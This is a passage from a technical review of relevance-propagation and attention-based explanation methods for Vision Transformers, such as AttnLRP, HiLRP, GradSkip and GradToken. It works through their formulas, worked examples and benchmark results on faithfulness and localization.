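| Gradient times activation | 2.52 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.20 |
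| AttnLRP | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| Constant attention | 2.52 | 0 | 0 | 2.52 |

AttnLRP passes on two thirds of the relevance here, and the bias term absorbs the rest. If all the scores were equal, the covariance would be zero and AttnLRP would pass on only half.

Its softmax rule can also assign different relevances when the model's output is the same. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the attention weights, but it changes the scores' relevances from 0.42 and 0 to 1.47 and −1.05.

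### Activations, position embeddings and unbalanced gradients

The feed-forward layers also need a rule, because GELU does not scale like a ReLU. For an input of −1, GELU outputs about −0.16, and gradient times activation multiplies the relevance by about −0.5, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it. Achtibat's team avoid this by passing relevance through the activation unchanged. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of the rules from Ali's team omitted this step and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

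Relevance can also be lost at the input, where the model adds a position embedding to each patch. Suppose one entry of a token is 4, with 3 from the pixels and 1 from the position, and its relevance is 8. The basic rule gives 6 to the pixels and 2 to the position, so a heatmap of the pixels alone loses a quarter of the total. Positional LRP, from *Revisiting LRP* (2025), fixes this by treating each input as a pair of a token and a position and propagating relevance to both. Adding the two parts in one heatmap restores the total, but a patch may then be bright because of its position rather than its content.

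*LibraGrad* (2025) corrects unbalanced gradients for gradient-based explanations in general. It cuts some backward paths and rescales others, without changing the model's output, so that the contributions of inputs and biases again add up to the score. For example, the product of 0.5 and 4 is 2, but gradient times activation, summed over both factors, gives 4. Cutting one of the two backward paths or halving both reduces the total to 2.

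### Four rules for newer architectures

Many newer Vision Transformers contain operations the original lacks. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a calculation that needs less compute. HiLRP, which Nishankar and colleagues published in September 2026, covers these designs by breaking them into four types of operation.

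| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections, convolutions | Divide relevance by contribution, with extra weight on positive weights (the gamma rule) |
| Product of two input-dependent quantities | Queries times keys, attention weights times values | Hold one factor constant and give all relevance to the other |
| Normalization or gating | Softmax, LayerNorm, the denominator of linear attention | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
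| Reindexing | Splitting heads, cutting the grid into windows, shifting windows | Move each relevance along with its value |

Windowed attention needs no separate rule. Splitting the tokens into windows only reindexes them, and the calculation inside each window is ordinary attention. To merge patches, Swin joins four neighbouring tokens into one long vector, which is also reindexing, and applies a linear map. If an entry of the merged token has a relevance of 1 and the four patches contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 to it, they receive relevance of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The grid reduction in PVT is a strided convolution, so it counts as a linear map. Linear attention consists of products and a division.

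A sequence of operations conserves relevance if each operation does, so a new architecture needs no new derivation if these four types cover all its operations. They do not cover state-space models, which mix tokens by a recurrence, and they cover only part of MobileViT-v2, which has a layer that normalizes over the whole image. That layer subtracts an image-wide mean, which makes every location depend on every other. Nishankar's team tried holding the mean constant, but localization got worse and conservation did not improve.

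The same rules work for other starting scores. For CLIP, HiLRP can start from the cosine similarity between an image and a caption. Rescaling the image vector does not change this similarity, so unmodified gradients would again give relevance that sums to zero. HiLRP therefore holds the denominator of the similarity constant, as it does for LayerNorm.

### Totals on real networks

Nishankar's team first checked the rules in a reference program that uses 64-bit numbers. The rules conserved relevance to within $10^{-11}$ for seven kinds of attention, and the error for patch merging was about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. These checks confirm the algebra, but pretrained networks are a harder test because they also have biases and because HiLRP uses the gamma rule in their convolutions and patch embeddings.

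The table compares HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP, which uses unmodified gradients wherever it has no rule. For each of five pretrained networks, it gives the sum of the pixel relevances divided by the logit, averaged over 100 images. A ratio of 1 means exact conservation.

| Network | Naive AttnLRP | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
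| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The naive extension tripled the total relevance on Swin and lost it on the other networks. Its maps still located objects well, because values that add up to zero can have a clear peak. A user would not notice the failure without checking the sum.

Missing a single normalization layer is enough to break conservation. The widely used timm library defines its own variants of these layers, so software that replaces only the standard LayerNorm can miss them without producing an error. HiLRP's software checks for normalization layers without a rule and stops if it finds one.

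HiLRP's totals are better but far from exact. On EfficientViT-B1, the pixel relevances sum to only 13% of the logit, so they cannot be read as shares of the score. Nishankar's team claim exact conservation only for the tokens, and they attribute the loss at the pixels to the gamma rule in the patch embeddings and early convolutions. The theory does not determine how strong that rule should be. On EfficientViT-B2, relevance inflated sharply when they reduced its strength toward zero.

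They also compared the two ways of handling attention. The Taylor rule for softmax retained 0.29 of the relevance, while treating attention as constant retained 0.82, so HiLRP treats it as constant by default. On ViT-Base, however, the Taylor rule located objects better even though its conservation error was more than twice as large.

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, 2026) fine-tuned DINOv3, a self-supervised Vision Transformer, to recognize individual gorillas. They report that constant attention conserved relevance "substantially better" on this model than the full AttnLRP rules, but they give no figures. This is weak evidence by itself, although it agrees with the HiLRP comparison on different networks.

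The same study shows how much the last step, assigning relevance to pixels, affects the maps. Gradient times input gives a black pixel no relevance, whatever its gradient, because its value is zero. This made the maps uninformative for dark gorillas against bright backgrounds. Nolting and colleagues therefore multiplied the gradient by each pixel's difference from the image's mean colour. If the mean value is 0.6 and a black pixel has a gradient of −2, its relevance changes from 0 to $(0 - 0.6) \cdot (-2) = 1.2$. The new reference colour generally changes the total relevance too, so any comparison of that total with the score has to account for the change.

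### Different maps with the same total

Exact conservation does not determine how to divide the score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$, where the relevance of each multiplication is split evenly between its two factors. If a program first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Both results add up to 24, and the programs differ only in the order of multiplication.

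Other ways of dividing the relevance also conserve the total. Treating the calculation as a single product of three factors would give 8 to each. If the factor 4 is the value vector's entry, holding the other two constant gives it all 24, whichever multiplication comes first. Holding attention constant therefore avoids the dependence on order, but it assigns nothing to the other two factors, even though setting any one of the three to zero lowers the output by 24. The effects of setting each factor to zero separately add up to 72, so no method that conserves the total can reproduce all three.

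You's team confirmed the dependence on order in a small network with linear attention, trained on images of handwritten digits. They computed the attention product in two orders, with the same weights and therefore the same outputs. The AttnLRP maps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering, but linear attention in models such as EfficientViT allows it.

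They also compared relevance with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single word is removed. They used BERT on two sets of movie reviews. The correlation was 0.52 for constant attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP on the short reviews, and 0.26 and 0.25 on the longer ones. Most of the gain came from holding attention constant in the middle and later layers.

You et al. suspect that the softmax rule is a major source of error. A Taylor expansion describes small changes in the scores, but removing a word can change them a lot. But when they removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79), and constant attention separated them better on the long ones (6.75 against 6.36). The preference for constant attention therefore depends partly on whether the user wants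 to know the effect of removing one word or many.

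## Starting relevance propagation from a class activation map

LRP starts from a logit, while attention rollout and GenAtt start from an identity matrix. Propagation can also start from a class activation map over the last layer's tokens. The map shows which tokens mattered for the class, so propagation only has to trace where in the image those tokens got their information. In the earlier example of a bright cell over empty sky, if the cell's token had taken most of its content from a nearby bird, it would pass most of its relevance back to the bird.

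### What each starting point makes class-specific

The procedure begins with a relevance $R^L_n$ for each patch token $n$ at the last layer, for example its activations multiplied by their gradients. It then carries these values down one block at a time:

$$R^{\ell-1} = \beta_\ell\, W_\ell^{\top} R^{\ell} + (1-\beta_\ell)\,R^{\ell}.$$

Row $n$ of $W_\ell$ gives the share of token $n$'s information that came from each token, usually based on its attention weights. Multiplying by the transposed matrix passes token $n$'s relevance back to the tokens it attended to. The attention share $\beta_\ell$ sets how much relevance is passed back this way, and the rest stays with the same token to represent the skip connection. When the relevance reaches the input tokens, the software arranges the values on the patch grid.

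An identity matrix contains no information about the class. Multiplying the matrices of all blocks and reading the class token's row gives the same result as starting with a relevance of 1 on the class token and 0 on every patch, then working backward. Any class information must therefore come from the matrices, as it does in GenAtt.

When propagation starts from a logit, the class first affects the relevance at the final linear layer, whose weights determine which entries of the class token receive relevance. LRP keeps a separate relevance value for every entry of every token, so the class can influence how relevance is distributed at every layer down to the input, although some propagation rules largely remove this influence. *Softmax gradient LRP*, from *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), also takes the competing classes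 into account, because starting from the target class alone can assign relevance to the wrong regions.

A class activation map provides class-specific starting values for relevance propagation, but only one per token. On pooled convolutional networks, stopping LRP early produces such a map, but summing over the features discards information needed to propagate relevance further. Suppose a token took 40% of its content from a dog patch and 60% from a cat patch, and its high value for "dog" came entirely from the dog content. Propagation by attention would send 60% of the token's relevance to the cat patch. LRP could send more than 40% to the dog patch because it tracks which of the token's features contributed to the "dog" value.

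In *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that matrices describing the flow between patches are not expressive enough on their own to explain Vision Transformers accurately.

### How GradSkip computes a map

GradSkip, which Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues describe in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (July 2026), follows this procedure. They wanted to replace two common simplifications, equal weights for all attention heads and a fixed weight for the skip path, with estimates from the model.

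Let $O^\ell_n$ be the vector of patch token $n$ at layer $\ell$, and $G^\ell_n$ the gradient of the class score with respect to it. GradSkip first rescales the gradients so that every layer has the same overall magnitude:

$$\tilde G^\ell = \frac{\mu}{\lVert G^\ell\rVert_F}\,G^\ell ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\mu$ is the average of this magnitude over all layers. The starting relevance is then the absolute gradient times the absolute activation, divided by the total over all patches:

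$$R^L_n = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde G^L_{n,k}|\,|O^L_{n,k}|}{\sum_m\sum_k |\tilde G^L_{m,k}|\,|O^L_{m,k}|}.$$

This resembles HiResCAM in keeping a separate gradient for every position, but it discards the signs.

For each head $h$, GradSkip computes two scores. The gradient flow, $\sum_{n,m} A^h_{nm}\lVert\tilde G_m\rVert$, is high if the head attends to tokens with large gradients. GradSkip sets it to zero for heads whose flow is below a fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's highest, then divides the remaining values by their sum. The other score is the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when attention is spread evenly and close to 1 when a few entries hold nearly all of it. GradSkip divides the Gini coefficients by their sum, then mixes the two scores with a weight $\alpha$ for the gradient flow. The default settings are $\gamma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.5$.

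Suppose four heads have gradient flows of 10, 8, 4 and 2 and Gini coefficients of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The threshold is 2.5, so the last flow becomes zero. The final weights are about 0.41, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.13. The last head keeps some weight because the filter doesn't apply to its Gini coefficient.

A head can have a high Gini coefficient without attending to anything meaningful. On a 14 by 14 grid, a head in which every patch attends only to itself has a coefficient of about 0.995. The coefficient is also the same for every class.

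With $\omega_h$ for the final head weights, the matrix for propagation is

$$W^\ell_{nm} \propto \Big(\sum_h \omega_h A^h_{nm}\Big)\,\lVert \tilde G^\ell_n\rVert\,\lVert O^\ell_m\rVert ,$$

with each row rescaled to add up to 1. The attention share compares the tokens at a layer with those at the layer below:

$$\beta_\ell = \frac{\sum |\tilde G^\ell \odot O^\ell|}{\sum |\tilde G^\ell \odot O^\ell| + \sum |\tilde G^\ell \odot O^{\ell-1}|}.$$

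GradSkip then applies the propagation step above and rescales the result to keep the total unchanged.

As an example of one step, take three patches with relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an attention share of 0.4, and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25&0.25\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Through attention, the first patch receives $0.6\cdot0.5 + 0.3\cdot0.2 + 0.1\cdot0.1 = 0.37$. The other two receive 0.34 and 0.29. Mixing these with the original values gives

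$$0.4\,(0.37,\,0.34,\,0.29) + 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1) = (0.508,\,0.316,\,0.176).$$

The first patch is still the most relevant, but some of its relevance has moved to the patches it attended to. The values still add up to 1.

### Steps that cancel out

The example needed no final rescaling, and in general this rescaling only corrects rounding errors. The step already preserves the total because each row of $W$ adds up to 1 and the two path weights add up to 1.

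The gradient rescaling has no effect either. It multiplies all gradients at a layer by the same number, which cancels in the division in every later formula. The factor $\lVert\tilde G_n\rVert$ in the matrix also cancels, because it is the same for a whole row and each row is rescaled to 1. Class information therefore enters GradSkip only through the starting map, the gradient flow of the heads and the attention share.

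The attention share does not behave as intended. Buratti and colleagues write that a block should send most of its relevance through the skip connection when it leaves its tokens nearly unchanged. But they describe $O^\ell$ as the block's output, which already includes what the skip connection carried. If the block changes nothing, $O^\ell$ equals $O^{\ell-1}$ and the attention share is 0.5. If it changes a single entry from 10 to 11, the share is $11/21$, or about 0.52, although the update makes up only $1/11$ of the result. Replacing $O^\ell$ with the update $O^\ell - O^{\ell-1}$ would give a share of $1/11$, which is much closer to the stated aim.

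Too much attention at each step can erase the starting map. If the same matrix and attention share apply for eleven steps, the number GradSkip takes in a 12-block model, the three patches end with relevances of 0.24, 0.29 and 0.47. The patch that started with the least relevance now has the most, because it receives the most attention. Starting with the opposite ranking, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, as for another class, gives 0.21, 0.26 and 0.53, so both maps end with the same ranking. Real attention matrices differ between blocks, and GradSkip's also differ somewhat between classes, so this example shows a possible failure rather than the typical result.

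### Absolute values and a fixed total

Taking absolute values makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it. In the earlier four-patch example, with averaged tokens and no LayerNorm, the signed map for "dog" was 8, 0, −2 and −2. GradSkip's starting relevances would be 0.67, 0, 0.17 and 0.17, so the two patches that lowered the logit would together receive a third of the relevance.

A class with exactly opposite weights would have the same starting map. The later steps cannot separate the two classes, because GradSkip uses gradients only through absolute values and magnitudes. In a medical model with a single output, where a high score means "diseased" and a low score means "healthy", the maps for the two diagnoses would be identical. A radiologist could not tell whether a highlighted region supported the diagnosis or counted against it.

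GradSkip conserves its total, but that total is always 1, regardless of the logit. In the four-patch example, doubling the final layer's weights doubles the logit from 1 to 2 but leaves the map unchanged. A patch with a relevance of 0.2 therefore has 20% of the map's total, not 20% of the score.

### Which tokens supply the starting map

The starting formula works for models without a class token, such as SegFormer, which the segmentation experiments used. The classification experiments used ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. The last patch outputs of these two models normally have zero gradient, so the formula would divide zero by zero. The published results for them must therefore come from other tokens or from modified models.

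Buratti and colleagues do not specify which tokens they used and promise to release the code only after publication. If they used the output of the last block's first LayerNorm, which Wall and colleagues call a common choice, GradSkip's starting map would be CDAM with absolute values.

With that choice, the relevance would already belong to the tokens entering the last block, so the next step should pass it through the attention of the block below. GradSkip's formulas instead start with the last block's attention between patches, which has no effect on the logit, and stop before the first block's attention. In a 12-block model, they use the attention of blocks 12 to 2, but the tokens would require blocks 11 to 1.

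GradSkip also excludes the class token from propagation, so it can miss evidence that reached this token in earlier blocks and never appears in the last layer's patch tokens. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the token may discard useful class information.

SegFormer avoids the class-token problem but raises others. Its stages have grids of different sizes, and it shrinks the grid of keys and values in some attention layers, so its attention matrices are not all square. The published formulas assume square matrices with the same number of tokens in every layer. They also start from a single class score, whereas a segmentation model produces a score for every location. Buratti and colleagues don't explain how they combined these scores.

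### Faithfulness, segmentation and cost

Buratti and colleagues tested classification on 5,000 ImageNet validation images and on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images. They combined insertion and deletion into one score and filled removed pixels with the mean colour, black or random values. They also used the Faithfulness Violation Test, which counts how often a feature's relevance contradicts its effect on the output. For segmentation, they used ADE20K, a set of scenes with 150 categories.

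The table compares GradSkip with some of its competitors. The faithfulness scores are for ViT-Base on ImageNet, with the mean colour as filler. Compute is in billions of floating-point operations per map, also on ViT-Base. MUTEX, an earlier method by four of the same researchers, builds masks from the attention matrices and tests them in many forward passes.

| Method | Insertion–deletion (higher is better) | Violations (lower is better) | Pointing Game | Cost | Segmentation overlap |
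|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.868 | 69 | 0.371 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.861 | 1,003 | 0.241 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.805 | 85 | 0.104 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.768 | 378 | 0.147 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.484 | 67 | 0.163 |

GradSkip outperformed Transformer attribution and AttnLRP by a wide margin on every quality measure. Its lead over MUTEX was small except in segmentation, but GradSkip needed only about a fourteenth of MUTEX's computation. It needed no less computation than AttnLRP, since both need only one forward and one backward pass.

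The results on other models and data were broadly similar. On DeiT-Base, GradSkip scored 0.47 for insertion–deletion, compared with 0.37 for Finer-CAM, 0.31 for AttnLRP and 0.29 for Transformer attribution. MUTEX did slightly better than GradSkip at the Pointing Game (0.837 against 0.831). On BloodMNIST with ViT-Base, GradSkip scored 0.49 and MUTEX 0.46. Finer-CAM had slightly fewer violations than GradSkip on ViT-Base when the filler was random (0.13 against 0.14).

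These results should be treated with some caution because the baselines are weak. AttnLRP's Pointing Game score is lower than the 61% that Nishankar and colleagues measured for a random point on other images. Other benchmarks also rank some of these methods differently.

The segmentation results depend on an unclear threshold. Buratti and colleagues write that they kept the 75% most relevant pixels of each map, but their example figures show pixels with a value above 0.75. They attribute Finer-CAM's low overlap to its maps covering too much of the image, but if every method kept 75% of the pixels, all the masks would be the same size. A threshold of 0.75 on the values would fit their explanation better and would favour methods with concentrated maps.

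### Ablations without a test of the starting map

Buratti and colleagues varied the two settings for head weights on ImageNet with ViT-Base. The table gives the insertion–deletion score with the mean colour as filler.

| Setting | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold $\gamma$ | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Weight of gradient flow $\alpha$ | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

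Each parameter has a value that clearly worked best. Gradient flow and sparsity worked better together than either did alone. Even the worst setting scored higher than the 0.29 of Transformer attribution and AttnLRP. The advantage over MUTEX is less certain, because every setting in the table except the best one scored below MUTEX's 0.43.

The researchers chose these settings using the ImageNet validation set, and their test images came from the same set. The scores at the chosen settings are identical to those in the main comparison for all three fillers and both faithfulness measures, so the researchers may have tuned and tested on the same images. They also tuned the competing methods, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how well GradSkip's settings work on new images.

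The filter has a surprisingly large effect. Removing it changes no head's weight by more than about 0.04 in the four-head example, but on ViT-Base it lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.37 and raised the share of violations from 0.11 to 0.26. Buratti and colleagues attribute this to noise from heads with little gradient flow, but did not test that explanation directly.

In a separate test of sparsity, using only the quarter of heads with the highest Gini coefficients raised the insertion–deletion score by 0.264 on average compared with using all heads, while using the quarter with the lowest reduced it by 0.091. The gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.210 for the sparsest quarter.

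None of these experiments changes the starting map, for example by using signed values, a uniform map or ordinary Grad-CAM. None tests the starting map without propagation or ablates the skip-path formula. GradSkip's results therefore show that the whole combination performed well in these tests, but not that starting from a CAM-like map was the reason.

### GradToken's test with and without propagation

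Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GradToken*, provide part of the missing comparison. GradToken also computes a class-specific map at the last layer and refines it with attention from earlier blocks. It avoids the zero-gradient problem by using the class token's query, which does affect the logit. For each head, the value of patch $n$ is its key multiplied by the gradient of that query:

$$M_n = k_n \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial q_0} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_h}}\sum_m a_m\,(g_m-\bar g)\,(k_m\cdot k_n).$$

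The expression on the right uses the notation of the CDAM formula. The factor $a_m(g_m-\bar g)$ is the change in the logit when the attention score of token $m$ rises slightly. A patch therefore gets a high value if its key resembles the keys of tokens whose attention scores would raise the class logit if increased. Because the value measures similarity between keys rather than contribution to the logit, two patches with the same key get the same value even if their contents push the logit in opposite directions.

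GradToken then averages the attention matrices of all heads and all blocks except the last, and multiplies the map by this average. Cheng and colleagues leave out the last block because its patch outputs received no training signal. Finally, they set negative values to zero in each head and average the heads.

On the ImageNet images with outlined objects that Chefer's team used, propagation raised the map's mean intersection over union from 58.28% to 68.24%. Refining a class-specific map with attention from earlier layers can thus improve localization considerably.

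However, much of the gain did not require tracing relevance between patches. Cheng and colleagues also tried multiplying each patch's value by its rollout score, which is the same for every class and moves no relevance between patches. This raised the overlap to 65.43%, about seven of the ten points gained. The attention may have helped mostly by suppressing the background.

GradToken also propagates relevance in an unusual direction. It multiplies the map by the attention matrix instead of its transpose, so a patch gains relevance when it attends to relevant patches, not when relevant patches attend to it. In the three-patch example, the matrix gives 0.40, 0.32 and 0.17, while the transpose gives 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. GradToken's method smooths the map over patches that attend to one another. This can fill holes in an object, as in the paper's example of a dog whose eyes were missing from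 the original map, but it does not trace information back to its source.

With only the attention of block 11, all three segmentation scores were worse than with no propagation. Adding earlier blocks improved the scores, which surpassed those of the original map at block 8 and peaked around the first two blocks.

Removing negative values before averaging the heads affected the overlap even more than propagation did. When the heads were averaged without this step, the overlap fell from 68.24% to 51.32%. In one photograph of a dog, six of the 12 heads had negative values on the dog, and these outweighed the positive ones. As with Grad-CAM's ReLU, the better localization from removing negative values does not show that those values were wrong.

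GradToken also beat Transformer attribution on faithfulness. When Cheng and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 15.97 for GradToken and 17.03 for Transformer attribution (lower is better). When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the areas were 58.37 and 54.16 (higher is better). They did not repeat these tests without propagation, so the improvement from propagation is established only for segmentation. GradToken's segmentation lead over older methods is also partly uncertain, because they searched for the best threshold for GradToken but copied several baseline scores from an earlier paper by Chefer's team, who used each map's mean as the threshold.

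### Two methods that start without a class activation map

Transition Attention Maps, a 2021 method introduced by Yuan, Li and colleagues in *Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*, resembles GradSkip but starts from the class token's attention in the last block, averaged over heads. This starting point is the same for every class, and the method moves it down through the blocks with a fixed attention share of one half. Only the last step depends on the class. It multiplies the result by gradients of the class score with respect to the last block's attention. To reduce noise, the method averages these gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness.

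Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP), which Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, introduced in April 2026, does use a class activation map, but not as the starting relevance. It starts from the identity matrix and uses a Grad-CAM map to change the attention matrix of every block. With $d_m$ for the Grad-CAM value of token $m$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the matrix is

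$$T^\ell_{nm} = \frac{(\bar A^\ell + I)_{nm}\,d_n d_m}{\sum_j (\bar A^\ell + I)_{nj}\,d_n d_j}.$$

The class token always has a value of 1. Jo and colleagues prove that the factor $d_n$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. DAP therefore gives more weight to information from patches that Grad-CAM highlights, whichever token receives it.

| Method | Starting values | Where the class enters | Skip path |
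|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | Absolute gradient times activation | Starting map, head weights and attention share | Estimated for each block |
| GradToken | Keys times the class token's query gradient | Starting map | Left out |
| Transition Attention Maps | Class token's attention in the last block | Final multiplication by gradients | Fixed at one half |
| DAP | Identity matrix | Every block, through a Grad-CAM map | Identity, reweighted by Grad-CAM |
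| GenAtt | Identity matrix | Every block, through attention gradients | Fixed at 1 |

In both Transition Attention Maps and DAP, the class signal stays at the positions it had late in the network. Suppose the token at a cat patch holds the information about the dog that raised the "dog" logit. Transition Attention Maps can carry attention back to the dog patch, but if the gradient there is zero, the final multiplication erases that attention. DAP favours the cat patch even in the first block, where its token still describes only the cat. GradSkip can move the class signal itself back to the dog patch, which is the main advantage of using a CAM-like map as the starting relevance.

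Yuan and colleagues measured how propagation affected faithfulness. Removing it raised the deletion score on ViT-Base from 13.07 to 15.91 (lower is better) and reduced the insertion score from 61.92 to 57.92. Segmentation overlap fell from 58.54% to 52.50%. Stopping propagation at block 4 worked better than full propagation, with a deletion score of 12.77, an insertion score of 63.23 and an overlap of 63.37%. The researchers suggest that the first blocks mainly process features common to many classes. These results support tracing attention through earlier blocks, but they come from a method whose starting point contains no class information.

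The DAP ablation is less favourable, since adding the class signal to every block made almost no difference to either measure tested. On ViT-Base, Jo and colleagues compared DAP with plain rollout multiplied once by the Grad-CAM map at the end. Their class-sensitivity score, which is higher when the maps for the two most likely classes differ more, was 0.259 for DAP and 0.252 for the single multiplication. When the classifier saw only the top 10% of patches, it kept 63.3% of its confidence with DAP and 62.9% with the single multiplication.

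DAP had a clearer advantage in how concentrated its maps were and how closely the maps from earlier blocks resembled the final one. Both results follow largely from its design, because multiplying by the same Grad-CAM map in every block concentrates relevance on the same patches. The resemblance score is also hard to interpret because it was 0.865 in the ablation but 0.103 in the main comparison for the same model and sampling method, and Jo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

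Grad-CAM alone performed almost as well as DAP on several measures. On the same 800 images with ViT-Base, deletion was 0.248 for Grad-CAM and 0.249 for DAP, insertion was 0.748 and 0.755, and class sensitivity 0.262 and 0.259. DAP did better at preserving confidence with 10% of the patches (0.633 against 0.570). On ViT-Tiny, DAP was worse than plain rollout on both deletion and insertion. Jo and colleagues tested only ImageNet classifiers with the standard ViT design, so their results do not show how the method would perform on models without a class token.

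## Tests of faithfulness and localization

Most scores for Transformer methods so far come from papers that proposed one of the methods they compared. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark without proposing a new method. They applied 13 methods to eight pretrained networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer designs. They used 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and explained the class each network predicted.

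Among CAM and LRP methods, the benchmark tested only Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and AttnLRP. It left out HiResCAM, LayerCAM, Score-CAM, Finer-CAM, Relevance-CAM and the token-based CDAM and DAAM. It also left out Transformer attribution, GenAtt, GradSkip, GradToken, Transition Attention Maps and DAP. The benchmark therefore provides no independent evidence on whether a class activation map is a good starting relevance. The researchers excluded older LRP rules because the standard software for them does not run on these Transformers.

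### Where the maps point on ViT-Base

The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. RISE and LIME hide parts of the image and estimate relevance from the changes in the class score. Max-Sensitivity, in the last column, measures stability.

| Method | Pointing Game | Energy-based version | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) |
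|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 | 16.41 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |

A random point scores 0.61 because this version of the Pointing Game counts any point in the object's bounding box as a hit, and the average box covers 59% of the image. Rollout is barely better than chance, and Grad-CAM++ is worse.

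The energy-based Pointing Game considers the whole map and uses the object's exact outline. With $H_p$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, it measures the share of the total that falls on the object:

$$\mathrm{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} H_p}{\sum_{p} H_p}.$$

A uniform map scores 0.18, the average share of the image inside the outline. Nearly half of Grad-CAM's map lies off the object, even though its peak is almost always inside the box. Grad-CAM++'s peak is often in the wrong place, but its map as a whole is weighted towards the object. On Swin, Grad-CAM's score falls from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51.

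Nishankar and colleagues conclude that much of Grad-CAM's apparent superiority comes from the bounding boxes. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by the energy-based measure. On ViT-B/16, however, Grad-CAM still clearly outperforms the five other methods they scored this way.

Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from how they treated negative values. They took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. If a gradient map has a total of 6 on the object and −4 on the background, its energy-based score is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Grad-CAM's ReLU would remove the −4 and raise the score to 1. Evidence against the class on the background therefore lowers the score of a signed method but not Grad-CAM's.

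The Pointing Game scores may also come from fewer than 1,000 images. In the HiLRP paper, which has the same first author, Nishankar and colleagues report most of the same scores but for a sample of 100 images. In the benchmark, all 33 scores for PVT, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 end in an even digit, as in 0.62 and 0.88. A sample of 50 images would produce this pattern, which would be extremely unlikely with 1,000. With 100 images, AttnLRP's 0.83 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so its rank relative to LIME and SmoothGrad would be uncertain.

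### Stability under small changes

Max-Sensitivity is the largest change in a heatmap when the image changes slightly. The benchmark tried three small changes per image. Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps are nearly flat, and even an uninformative map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable.

Grad-CAM's stability score depends on the software. Nishankar and colleagues measured a mean of 1.94 for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 in their main results, but 0.27 in a second test with their own implementation on 100 images. AttnLRP's score of 0.93 lies between the two, so the benchmark doesn't establish which method is more stable on this network.

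Grad-CAM++ was unstable in both tests. In the second, its median was 2.03, but the value for one image was 523. The researchers attribute the instability to the denominator in the formula for its coefficients, which can come close to zero. They argue that global attention makes this more likely because every token affects the logit through the same softmax. Consistent with this, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin and PVT, but the researchers did not measure the denominators.

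The simplified formula from the section on CAM suggests another possible cause. Its coefficient is $1/(2 + gS)$, where $g$ is the gradient and $S$ the sum of the feature map. After a ReLU, $S$ is never negative, so a positive gradient gives a coefficient of at most 1/2. Patch tokens can have negative entries, so $S$ can be negative and bring the denominator close to zero. With a gradient of 0.1, a sum of −19 gives a coefficient of 10, and a sum of −19.9 gives 100.

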